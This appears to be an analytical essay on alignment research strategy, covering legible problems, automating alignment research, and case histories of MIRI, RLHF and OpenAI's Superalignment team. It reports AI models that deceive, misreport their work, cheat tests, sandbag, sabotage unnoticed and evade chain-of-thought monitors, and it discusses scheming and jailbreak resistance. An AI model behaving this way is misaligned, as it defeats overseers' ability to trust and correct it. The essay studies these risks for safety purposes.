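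The company's next decision is more telling, because it concerned alignment. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release at the end of September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. It had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The decision probably had a commercial cost. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, launched a model the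 same day, and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

So at least one company, OpenAI, has held back a system because of an alignment problem that its leaders understood, and it plans to return to the system after dealing with the problem. Dai's premise holds in this case. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. A Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the test results alone would have led it to hold the system back.

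The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests the opposite, because OpenAI released the model despite a safety problem it understood well enough to publish. Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that this was harder with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra was better aligned overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation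 of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

These decisions suggest that a legible problem does not always stop a release. A model that misreports its work causes trouble for every customer who relies on it, but one that could evade a monitor if told to may cause none for years. If companies delay releases mainly to fix problems that immediately affect customers, Dai's argument applies to fewer problems than he suggests, and leaders will neglect some problems they understand well.

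Dai's argument also depends on how long companies will delay a release. GPT-6 Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. If safety problems delay a release by one month, solving them instantly would lengthen the unsafe period by one month at most. The argument is serious only if companies would wait much longer, as they might for more dangerous systems. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one company. Days before OpenAI paused further work in August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

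### Illegible to whom?

Dai gave no examples of illegible problems in his post, because he expected most readers to dismiss any example as unreal. A few days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes flaws in particular alignment plans, dangers that arise from how people and AI systems interact, and the possibility that humanity could influence universes far larger than its own. Some readers may find the last item absurd, which illustrates how an illegible problem can look to outsiders much like something that isn't a problem.

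Before the list came out, one sceptic had suggested that perhaps legibility is a fairly good guide to importance and companies don't wait anyway, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. The sceptic also thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait until people had built a very capable system, as long as they could still correct it. But the sceptic granted that somebody has to decide when and how to correct the system, and that public pressure could lead them to replace right answers with wrong ones.

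Großmann argues that companies mostly test one model at a time, but well-behaved systems can behave badly as a group. He cites a 2026 study in which organisations made up of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. A company could fix every fault it found in its model and still miss problems that appear only when systems work together.

Another commenter doubted that researchers who work on current models disagree with Dai in principle. The commenter cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who chooses problems that AI companies are not yet working on but will need solutions to. In the commenter's view, many problems that seem legible to Dai are still illegible to executives and capabilities researchers, and somebody should have solutions ready when improving systems make those problems obvious. Dai is more pessimistic about whether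 leaders will ever notice the philosophical problems. He and Shlegeris could be following the same rule for choosing problems, but with different forecasts of what leaders will understand in time.

For this reason Dai came to favour a more general warning, which people could accept without agreeing with his list. Leaders probably don't realise that they shouldn't decide on a release based only on the problems they can see, and he thinks persuading them of this may be the most important work.

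### Alignment work as product development

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science, suspects that much alignment research helps companies sell chatbots. In the Reboot essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, she writes that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Her main example is RLHF, which she compares to a focus group. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for helpful, harmless and honest answers, and customers pay for those same qualities.

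She thinks such methods teach a chatbot to sound good but do little about the underlying model's capabilities, which were the original reason to worry about catastrophe. To show that polite answers can still contain problems, she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei. Two answers from models that are now several generations old are weak evidence about alignment methods, and a stereotype is far less serious than a catastrophe. She finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main lines of alignment research suit product development so well, but she does not want the companies to stop this research, and she does not claim that it will never prevent harm.

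Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, offer some support for part of this. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Collecting preferences is easier than settling what people value, and a company that wants satisfied customers may need only their preferences. However, they found the papers by following citations to four well-known works on training models to fit people's preferences or instructions, so the sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences.

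Critics inside the field extend the charge to research that is explicitly about catastrophe. An agenda may begin with superintelligent systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Researchers then look for the same behaviour in today's chatbots by placing them in situations where their goals conflict. According to these critics, such a test mostly shows that a chatbot can reason through the scenario it is given. The research gradually becomes evaluation and monitoring, which a company needs anyway before it can sell its product, so grants meant for neglected problems pay for work that already has commercial backers. Similarly, if charities paid engineers to make self-driving cars safer, the work would be useful but would also speed up the cars' adoption.

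The critics' point about commercial backers is in tension with Wei Dai's argument. If companies would do this work anyway, outside researchers who join in barely change the release date, so they do little harm as well as little good. Commercially valuable work can also have other value. For example, both customers and people trying to keep a system under control dislike it when the system conceals what it has done.

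Researchers who study current models reply that this work is how they find out when they are wrong. Anthropic's argument, as Jessica Dai reports it, is that people must study the most capable models to understand their risks. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives a more general reason. Carlsmith, a philosopher whose planned move to Anthropic prompted Wei Dai to think about legibility, observes that people have a good record of judging research they can check by experiment or mathematical proof. When they can only think and argue, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future, disagreements persist and good work is hard to tell from bad. He also notes that better models have allowed researchers to test ideas about deception and scalable oversight that were once purely theoretical.

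Some theorists answer that anyone who wants to build a safe superintelligence must first understand minds and values deeply, and that experiments can't supply that understanding. Carlsmith notes that engineers needed deep theories to build rockets and nuclear reactors, but that people could test those theories. His comparison applies to AI only to the extent that ideas about AI safety can be tested too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can now reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may not work beyond that level.

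### Handing the hard problems to AI

Many researchers who work on current models hope to build AI systems that will solve the hardest problems, which they don't expect to solve themselves. In terms of the timeline above, they hope that work on legible problems will cut the time needed to solve the illegible ones by more than a year.

Carlsmith's intermediate goal is a system that can safely do all the intellectual work in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an alignment MVP, after the business term "minimum viable product". An aligned superintelligence would meet this description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP and have its help with the rest. This route might work even if people could never reach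 the final goal without help. He also thinks people may have little choice but to use such help. If AI systems speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a few slow humans, the humans will probably run out of time.

The plan depends on people being able to tell whether the AI's research is any good. Carlsmith would begin with the kind that is easiest to check:

1. Automate experimental alignment research, which people can judge much as they judge research in physics or biology.
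2. Use the AI researchers to run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking AI work, including scalable oversight, interpretability and tests for scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals.
3. Use the improved methods to judge AI research on questions that no experiment can settle, and automate that research too.

Even good methods of checking have limits. Carlsmith writes that a crowd of untrained people could not judge a new paper on string theory, even if somebody split it into small parts and AI systems debated each part in front of them. When people can't judge the research directly, they have to judge the AI system that produced it. They might study how the system behaves on questions with known answers, or examine its internal computations, and then decide how far to trust it elsewhere. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that his AI researchers need only match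 the best humans.

He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If later models are scheming, he would look for another plan first, but he thinks people might still cautiously use them for work that humans could check very thoroughly. He also expects more ordinary difficulties. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work for a system to learn from, and companies may not spend enough money, computing power or effort on it. He has no clever answer to these difficulties, except that people must do the work and slow capabilities research enough to leave time for it. Overall, he thinks the plan has "a real shot".

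Bowkis and colleagues think a plan like this could end in catastrophe even if none of the AI systems is scheming. In the version they examine, each generation of automated researchers helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, people put the next generation to work, and it then helps assess its own successor. A wrong but convincing estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous system while believing it is safe.

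Such errors could come from ordinary training, without any attempt to deceive. When people train an AI researcher on their own judgement of its work, it learns to produce work that they approve of. If reviewers catch every arithmetical slip but usually overlook a badly chosen comparison, training will remove the slips and leave the bad comparisons. The remaining errors are systematic because they are all of a kind that reviewers tend to miss.

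Human researchers have blind spots too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to catch. An AI researcher may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. It may also produce so much work that reviewers hurry, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. But people noticed these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. It remains a prediction that errors in harder work would escape review, and the figures don't show that they would.

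A set of sound studies can also mislead. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system is not scheming. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose people start by thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then

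0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, roughly fifty times as high, although no single paper contains a mistake. Another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Carlsmith accepts that any case for trusting an alignment MVP must combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement, and that this is partly conceptual work. But he thinks people can check most of the experimental work that comes before it. Bowkis and colleagues find that the experimental work involves judgement too. An AI system that looks for faults in another model has to decide which faults to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. In early trials, including one at Anthropic, people chose the measure of success and AI agents tried to improve the results on it. Once agents also choose the measures, a flaw in a measure will affect all the research that uses it.

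Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI researchers for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge, and hope that the skill carries over. But an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns only what those tests measure, and the tests may be poor. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and existing methods aren't good at recombining uncertain answers that depend on one another, as the ten papers do.

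They propose experiments on both. For example, researchers could give an AI system the notes and code from a project that people finished after the system's training data ended, ask it to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the known results. They could also hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Wei Dai's illegible problems would be harder to test this way, because hardly any of them have an agreed answer.

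## Case histories of three research programmes

Arguments about future systems are hard to settle, so both sides also look at what earlier research achieved. Three programmes have ended or changed enough for critics to judge them: agent foundations at MIRI, RLHF, and OpenAI's Superalignment team.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI's theorists wanted to understand goal-directed machines in general before anyone built a dangerous one. As Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026), Soares said in 2015 that they were looking for what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Ngo used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does agent foundations research himself.

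MIRI studied how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself and other agents that can predict what it will do. It also studied how confident an agent should be in a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to prove, and when an agent could trust a more intelligent successor, a question that a self-improving system would face at every step. The work cost little compared with training large models. The largest grant MIRI had received by 2020 was about $7.7 million over two years, and it supported the whole institute.

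One example of the work is a result about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Each program scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

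Now let each program read the other's code before it chooses. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a trivial difference in the code would ruin the arrangement. In 2014, six researchers, including Yudkowsky and Christiano, published a study of a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, but in fact they cooperate:

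1. Let C be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that a proof of C exists. Each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and C will be true.
3. Step 2 is simple enough to write out as a formal proof. So the programs' own mathematics can prove "if C is provable, then C is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever a system can prove a sentence of that form, it can also prove C itself.
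5. So a proof of C exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Other programs can't exploit FairBot either. There is no valid proof that a program which always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it and gets 1 point instead of none. But FairBot misses an easy extra point against a program that always cooperates, and the researchers designed a more complicated program to fix this.

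The agents in this theorem are very different from current AI systems. The original FairBot can search through proofs forever, although a later version needs only a limited search. A language model doesn't decide what to do by searching for proofs, and nobody can read its billions of parameters as a statement of how it will behave. The contributor whom the paper credits with its main result now says that agent foundations has little connection with aligning the systems companies are building, and regards it as a very enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Another theorist, whom MIRI once supported, thinks it made important progress but could have done much more, and blames an echo chamber and too little attention to earlier research.

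MIRI gave up its hopes for technical research in stages. In 2018 it announced new research directions and stopped publishing its results by default, because it feared they might speed up capabilities research. At the end of 2020 it reported that these directions had largely failed. This verdict did not cover its earlier theorems. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and should at least fail with dignity. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and later that year it parted with its agent foundations team. Yudkowsky had already called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and in 2025 he and Soares published a popular book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

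MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research would not be finished in time. This doesn't settle whether it was the right research, since a sound approach can still take too long.

Ngo hopes that companies will build powerful systems with today's methods and that theorists will supply the understanding needed to align them. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both overlooked this combination because they treated a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build a different kind of AI from scratch. A sceptic replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, because a theory that simplifies so much is almost unimaginable until somebody finds it. He also compared what he hopes for with expected utility theory, which changed how people think about decisions.

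These examples are all successes, and Ngo admits that some fields have stayed messy. The theory does have a few early links to current models. A commenter on *What just happened?* listed several, including a study in which Kimi, a Chinese language model, became more favourable to one theory of rational choice after training on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Studies like this could show whether the theory is useful for understanding trained models, though none has yet made a model safer.

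### RLHF, from backflips to ChatGPT

RLHF began as a way to teach a machine something that people can recognise but can't define. In 2017, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised until the reward model scored it highly. Christiano and his colleagues saw this as a first step towards scalable oversight.

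Ngo argues that the first step became a product and the later steps mostly never happened. Researchers at OpenAI moved from toy tasks to language models. Amodei pushed to make the models larger, partly on the grounds that safety research needed more capable ones. The work on feedback led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better. In 2021, John Schulman's team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman justifying it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. One researcher who was there described ChatGPT, released in November 2022, to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It took ideas from InstructGPT and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code from WebGPT.

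Ngo thinks a researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done almost the same things. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Another researcher, then on a neighbouring team, recalls arguing at the time that the honesty justification for WebGPT was obviously poor.

The alignment step also took little computing power. OpenAI reported that applying RLHF to the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Any company with the computing power to train a large language model could therefore apply RLHF to it as well.

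### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

To show how much RLHF mattered, Ngo cites a result in which OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He adds that the larger model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers written by people. This matters because Christiano claims that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF.

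But the larger model in that sentence was ordinary GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. The chart Ngo refers to does involve a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI used it as the baseline, plotting how often raters preferred each of the other models to it. The small InstructGPT model had learned from written examples and then from RLHF, so the sentence Ngo quotes compares a model with both kinds of training to one with neither, and doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. The chart is more useful, because it shows that at each size raters preferred models trained with RLHF to models trained only on written examples. So RLHF did add something, but the hundredfold difference in size is a misleading measure of how much.

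Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Ngo that the small model had probably also overfitted to OpenAI's raters. The InstructGPT paper reports that raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which answers part of this worry. Ngo first said the point didn't change much, but later conceded that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

He also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and gave unhinged answers. One bad product is weak evidence, because Microsoft may have prepared the chatbot carelessly in other ways.

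### Christiano's defence and the missing counterfactual

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still stands behind the RLHF work he did from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible approaches to alignment rely on the kind of human judgements used in RLHF, so researchers need a working version before they can study how it fails. He rejects the "vague association" that treats all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

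Christiano also thinks RLHF did little to speed up capabilities. "Imitation learning works nearly as well," he wrote, and he considered the whole issue minor for companies' profits at the time. A commenter on his post was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success, saying that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. But OpenAI also built ChatGPT on a newer model than the original GPT-3 and trained it on conversations that people had written. The $10 billion guess is about the whole product, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

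Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, somebody else might have developed it soon afterwards. One participant in the discussion thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The participant thought the most likely world without RLHF is one in which cruder methods work just as well.

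Ngo replies that the people who would have developed RLHF anyway were often alignment researchers too. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and their first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to work on alignment directly. If all these people had held back, RLHF might have been delayed much longer than if only one of them had.

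Suppose that without alignment researchers, RLHF would have arrived *d* months later. Their work then brought forward its commercial effects by about *d* months and gave safety researchers about *d* extra months to learn from it. A defender can't assume that *d* is small when counting the harm and large when counting the benefit, which one commenter compared to accounting fraud. Critics can't assume the reverse. Nobody knows *d*, and the two sides disagree about how much a month of either effect is worth. Another commenter put the safety community's total acceleration of AI at two to four years at most, but gave no calculation.

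Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody can exploit suddenly. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. Ngo objected that safety researchers have found reasons to speed up one ingredient of AI after another, always assuming that some other ingredient would hold progress back. If they speed up every ingredient, none is left to hold it back. A defender answered that the argument had always been about how quickly the most dangerous period passes, not when it starts. Early progress may bring dangerous systems sooner, but developers will then have less computing power when those systems arrive, so the period may pass more slowly. That could be true even if Ngo is right that it will start earlier.

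Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply. He agrees that his approach resembles Christiano's and says he should change it if Christiano's made things worse, but he isn't convinced that it did. He argues that current systems could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't, that people can roughly follow their chains of thought, and that they can help with work that is hard to score. He thinks this is probably due in large part to building AI from language models. He also defends RLHF as a baseline. If researchers had tried debate first and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether debate added anything beyond the effect of the human ratings.

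Ngo answered that many of these things went well by luck, and that nobody can reliably do the calculation Marks was asking for. That difficulty counts against Ngo too, and he acknowledges he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His complaint is that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, a tendency he calls "pessimization", shouldn't be trusted with power. But to show that they did so because they were deceiving themselves, he has to rule out the possibility that they weighed the downsides sensibly and were unlucky.

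In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to teach models to write summaries. The researchers found that if they trained a model too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Yudkowsky praised them for foreseeing this problem and measuring it. When a commenter pointed out this praise, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards the view that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

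### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Their plan, like Carlsmith's, was to automate alignment research first. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the four years.

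This was a smaller promise than a fifth of the company's computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and so owed the team 20, or 5 a year for four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% to just over 1% in the fourth year.

In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting even the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI had not made clear how it would calculate the figure.

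The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, is about what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. People will be in this position if they build superintelligence. The researchers couldn't test that directly, so they had a small model label examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. They compared the result with the large model's performance after training on correct labels:

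share of the gap recovered = (result − small model's score) / (large model's best score − small model's score)

If the small model scores 60% and the large model could score 90%, a large model that scores 75% after training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap. The large models often recovered a substantial share of the gap on ordinary language tasks, and a change to the training method raised that share further. They recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task a reward model performs in RLHF. The team also warned that a superhuman system might be much better than these models at imitating its supervisors' mistakes.

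OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. But the team was caught up in a struggle over who ran the company when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate the work more closely.

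The Superalignment team's history is therefore little evidence about whether its plan could work, since nobody tried the plan with the promised resources. It is much better evidence about how reliable such promises are, because OpenAI publicly committed a definite share of a scarce resource to safety and, by the best available account, did not deliver it. An outside observer counted the team's end among several internal battles at the company that safety-minded people lost.

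Some of the team's remaining work came out in the summer of 2024, including papers on sparse autoencoders and on models that point out errors in other models' code. Leike moved to Anthropic to work on the same problems. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard to automate alignment research over the past year, and expects Leike had a lot to do with it. Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He also thinks Leike often concentrates on cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Ngo thinks somebody should work on those cases, but not in ways that leave people worse off if alignment is hard.

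Marks thinks such a plan has some chance of working. Ngo replied that people have no reliable signal of how close they are to a takeover, so the plan could seem to be working until it failed. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar fear.

### Did the theorists have better plans?

In his history, Ngo calls the early theorists' community a beacon of intellectual clarity and blames many later failures on people who compromised with AI companies. Wei Dai thinks this is too easy on the theorists. He argues that people are generally bad at strategy and philosophy, and that MIRI was too. For years it planned to build a safe, self-improving AI itself, with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Dai says that more funding for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this.

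Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to statements from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and a former employee's account of MIRI recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system that would carry out one decisive task. Ngo suspected Dai of overstating the case, but argued that even if Dai was right, MIRI meant to solve the theory first and so would never build anything dangerous if it got stuck.

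That is roughly what happened. MIRI got stuck and no dangerous system came of it, whereas the researchers who worked with companies helped create products whether or not they solved alignment. But MIRI's plan was harmless only as long as the theorists knew they were stuck. If they had wrongly believed the theory was finished, the next step would have been to build the AI. Dai's reply is therefore a reason not to treat bad strategy as a special fault of people who work on current models, although their mistakes may have had larger side effects.

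### How far the histories can be trusted

Ngo was at OpenAI when researchers decided that WebGPT counted as alignment work, and he can report the reason they gave. But he chose his cases to illustrate a pattern, and some of his evidence is from memory or second-hand. He first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with size, then withdrew the claim after commenters offered evidence about the paper's release. One of his source books lists Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling behind GPT-2, but Christiano told him this was wrong.

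Decisions not to pursue a project also tend to go unrecorded. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 its members discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. They published none of these ideas and worked on theory, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If many groups did the same, a history of the alignment research that advanced capabilities will make the field look more reckless than it was. Outsiders can hardly check such accounts, because anyone can claim to have held back a good idea.

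The three programmes also lack comparison cases that could show why their results differed. RLHF changed the industry, and it had the backing of companies that could sell the result. Agent foundations had a small budget and no product, and the Superalignment team didn't get the time or computing power it was promised. These histories fit both the view that easy problems win and the view that money decides which research succeeds. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what agent foundations might have achieved with OpenAI's resources, or how RLHF would have fared if nobody could have sold it.

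## Controlled tests of what the research achieves

Controlled tests can supply some of the comparisons that the case histories lack. Researchers can compare a safety method with a simpler one, or check whether safety scores rise anyway when developers build more capable models.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the second kind of check. If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress in safety. They call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Their test has four steps:

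1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. They used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that all the benchmarks have the same scale.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score.
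4. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A single capability score is a fair summary only if the benchmarks largely agree on which models are better. They did, and the first component accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models.

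Four invented models show how the calculation works. The last column gives the percentage of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) that each model resists.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.84 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −0.76 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 1.21 | 65 | 80 |
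| D | 70 | 40 | 1.40 | 60 | 55 |

With only two capability tests that broadly agree, the component weights them equally. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.26 below in maths, so its capability score is −(1.34 + 1.26) / √2, or −1.84. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

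The quiz puts the models in the same order as capability does, except that C and D are swapped. The squared rank differences sum to 2, which gives a correlation of 0.8. For jailbreaks the sum is 10 and the correlation is 0. A company that replaced model A with model D could advertise a 25-point gain in truthfulness without doing any safety research, even though D resists fewer jailbreaks than A.

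The real correlations covered almost the whole range.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long passages correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
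| GCG | It resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. The negative correlations are also a warning, because the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't.

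Small differences in a test's design can greatly change how its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. The correlation is −0.37 on questions where the passage doesn't settle the answer and 0.77 on those where it does. BBQ includes the second kind as a contrast to the first, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

### What a high correlation shows

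When the correlation is high, a difference in score between two models is poor evidence that safety research worked. The property may still be important, and a method that raises the score of one fixed model may still have succeeded. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could avoid much of the confusion by always comparing methods on the same model, but they say the field tends to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

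The correlation may also be partly the result of safety research. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post by some of the same researchers, noted that newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show what causes what, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which problems will remain as models grow. The post describes the ideal result as a training method that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. A safety method that succeeded completely and spread to every developer could therefore produce the correlation that looks like safetywashing.

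They advise safety researchers to leave problems that disappear with scale to capabilities researchers and work on the rest. They think abstract arguments are a poor way to tell which problems will disappear. For example, researchers have given similar justifications for two families of tests that measure whether a model withstands hostile inputs. Scores on an older test built from tricky sentences rose with capability (a correlation of 0.82), but resistance to jailbreaks did not. This is a fair criticism of theorists who make confident predictions about current models. It is much weaker against Soares, whose prediction is about systems whose abilities extend beyond their training. The "alignment" benchmarks in the study record which answers people or judge models prefer, so they can't test that prediction.

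### Later tests of the benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept 48 for most of the analysis, and asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, some correlations were close to zero or negative. A benchmark's method of collecting and scoring answers was a better predictor of which other benchmarks it resembled than its stated subject was.

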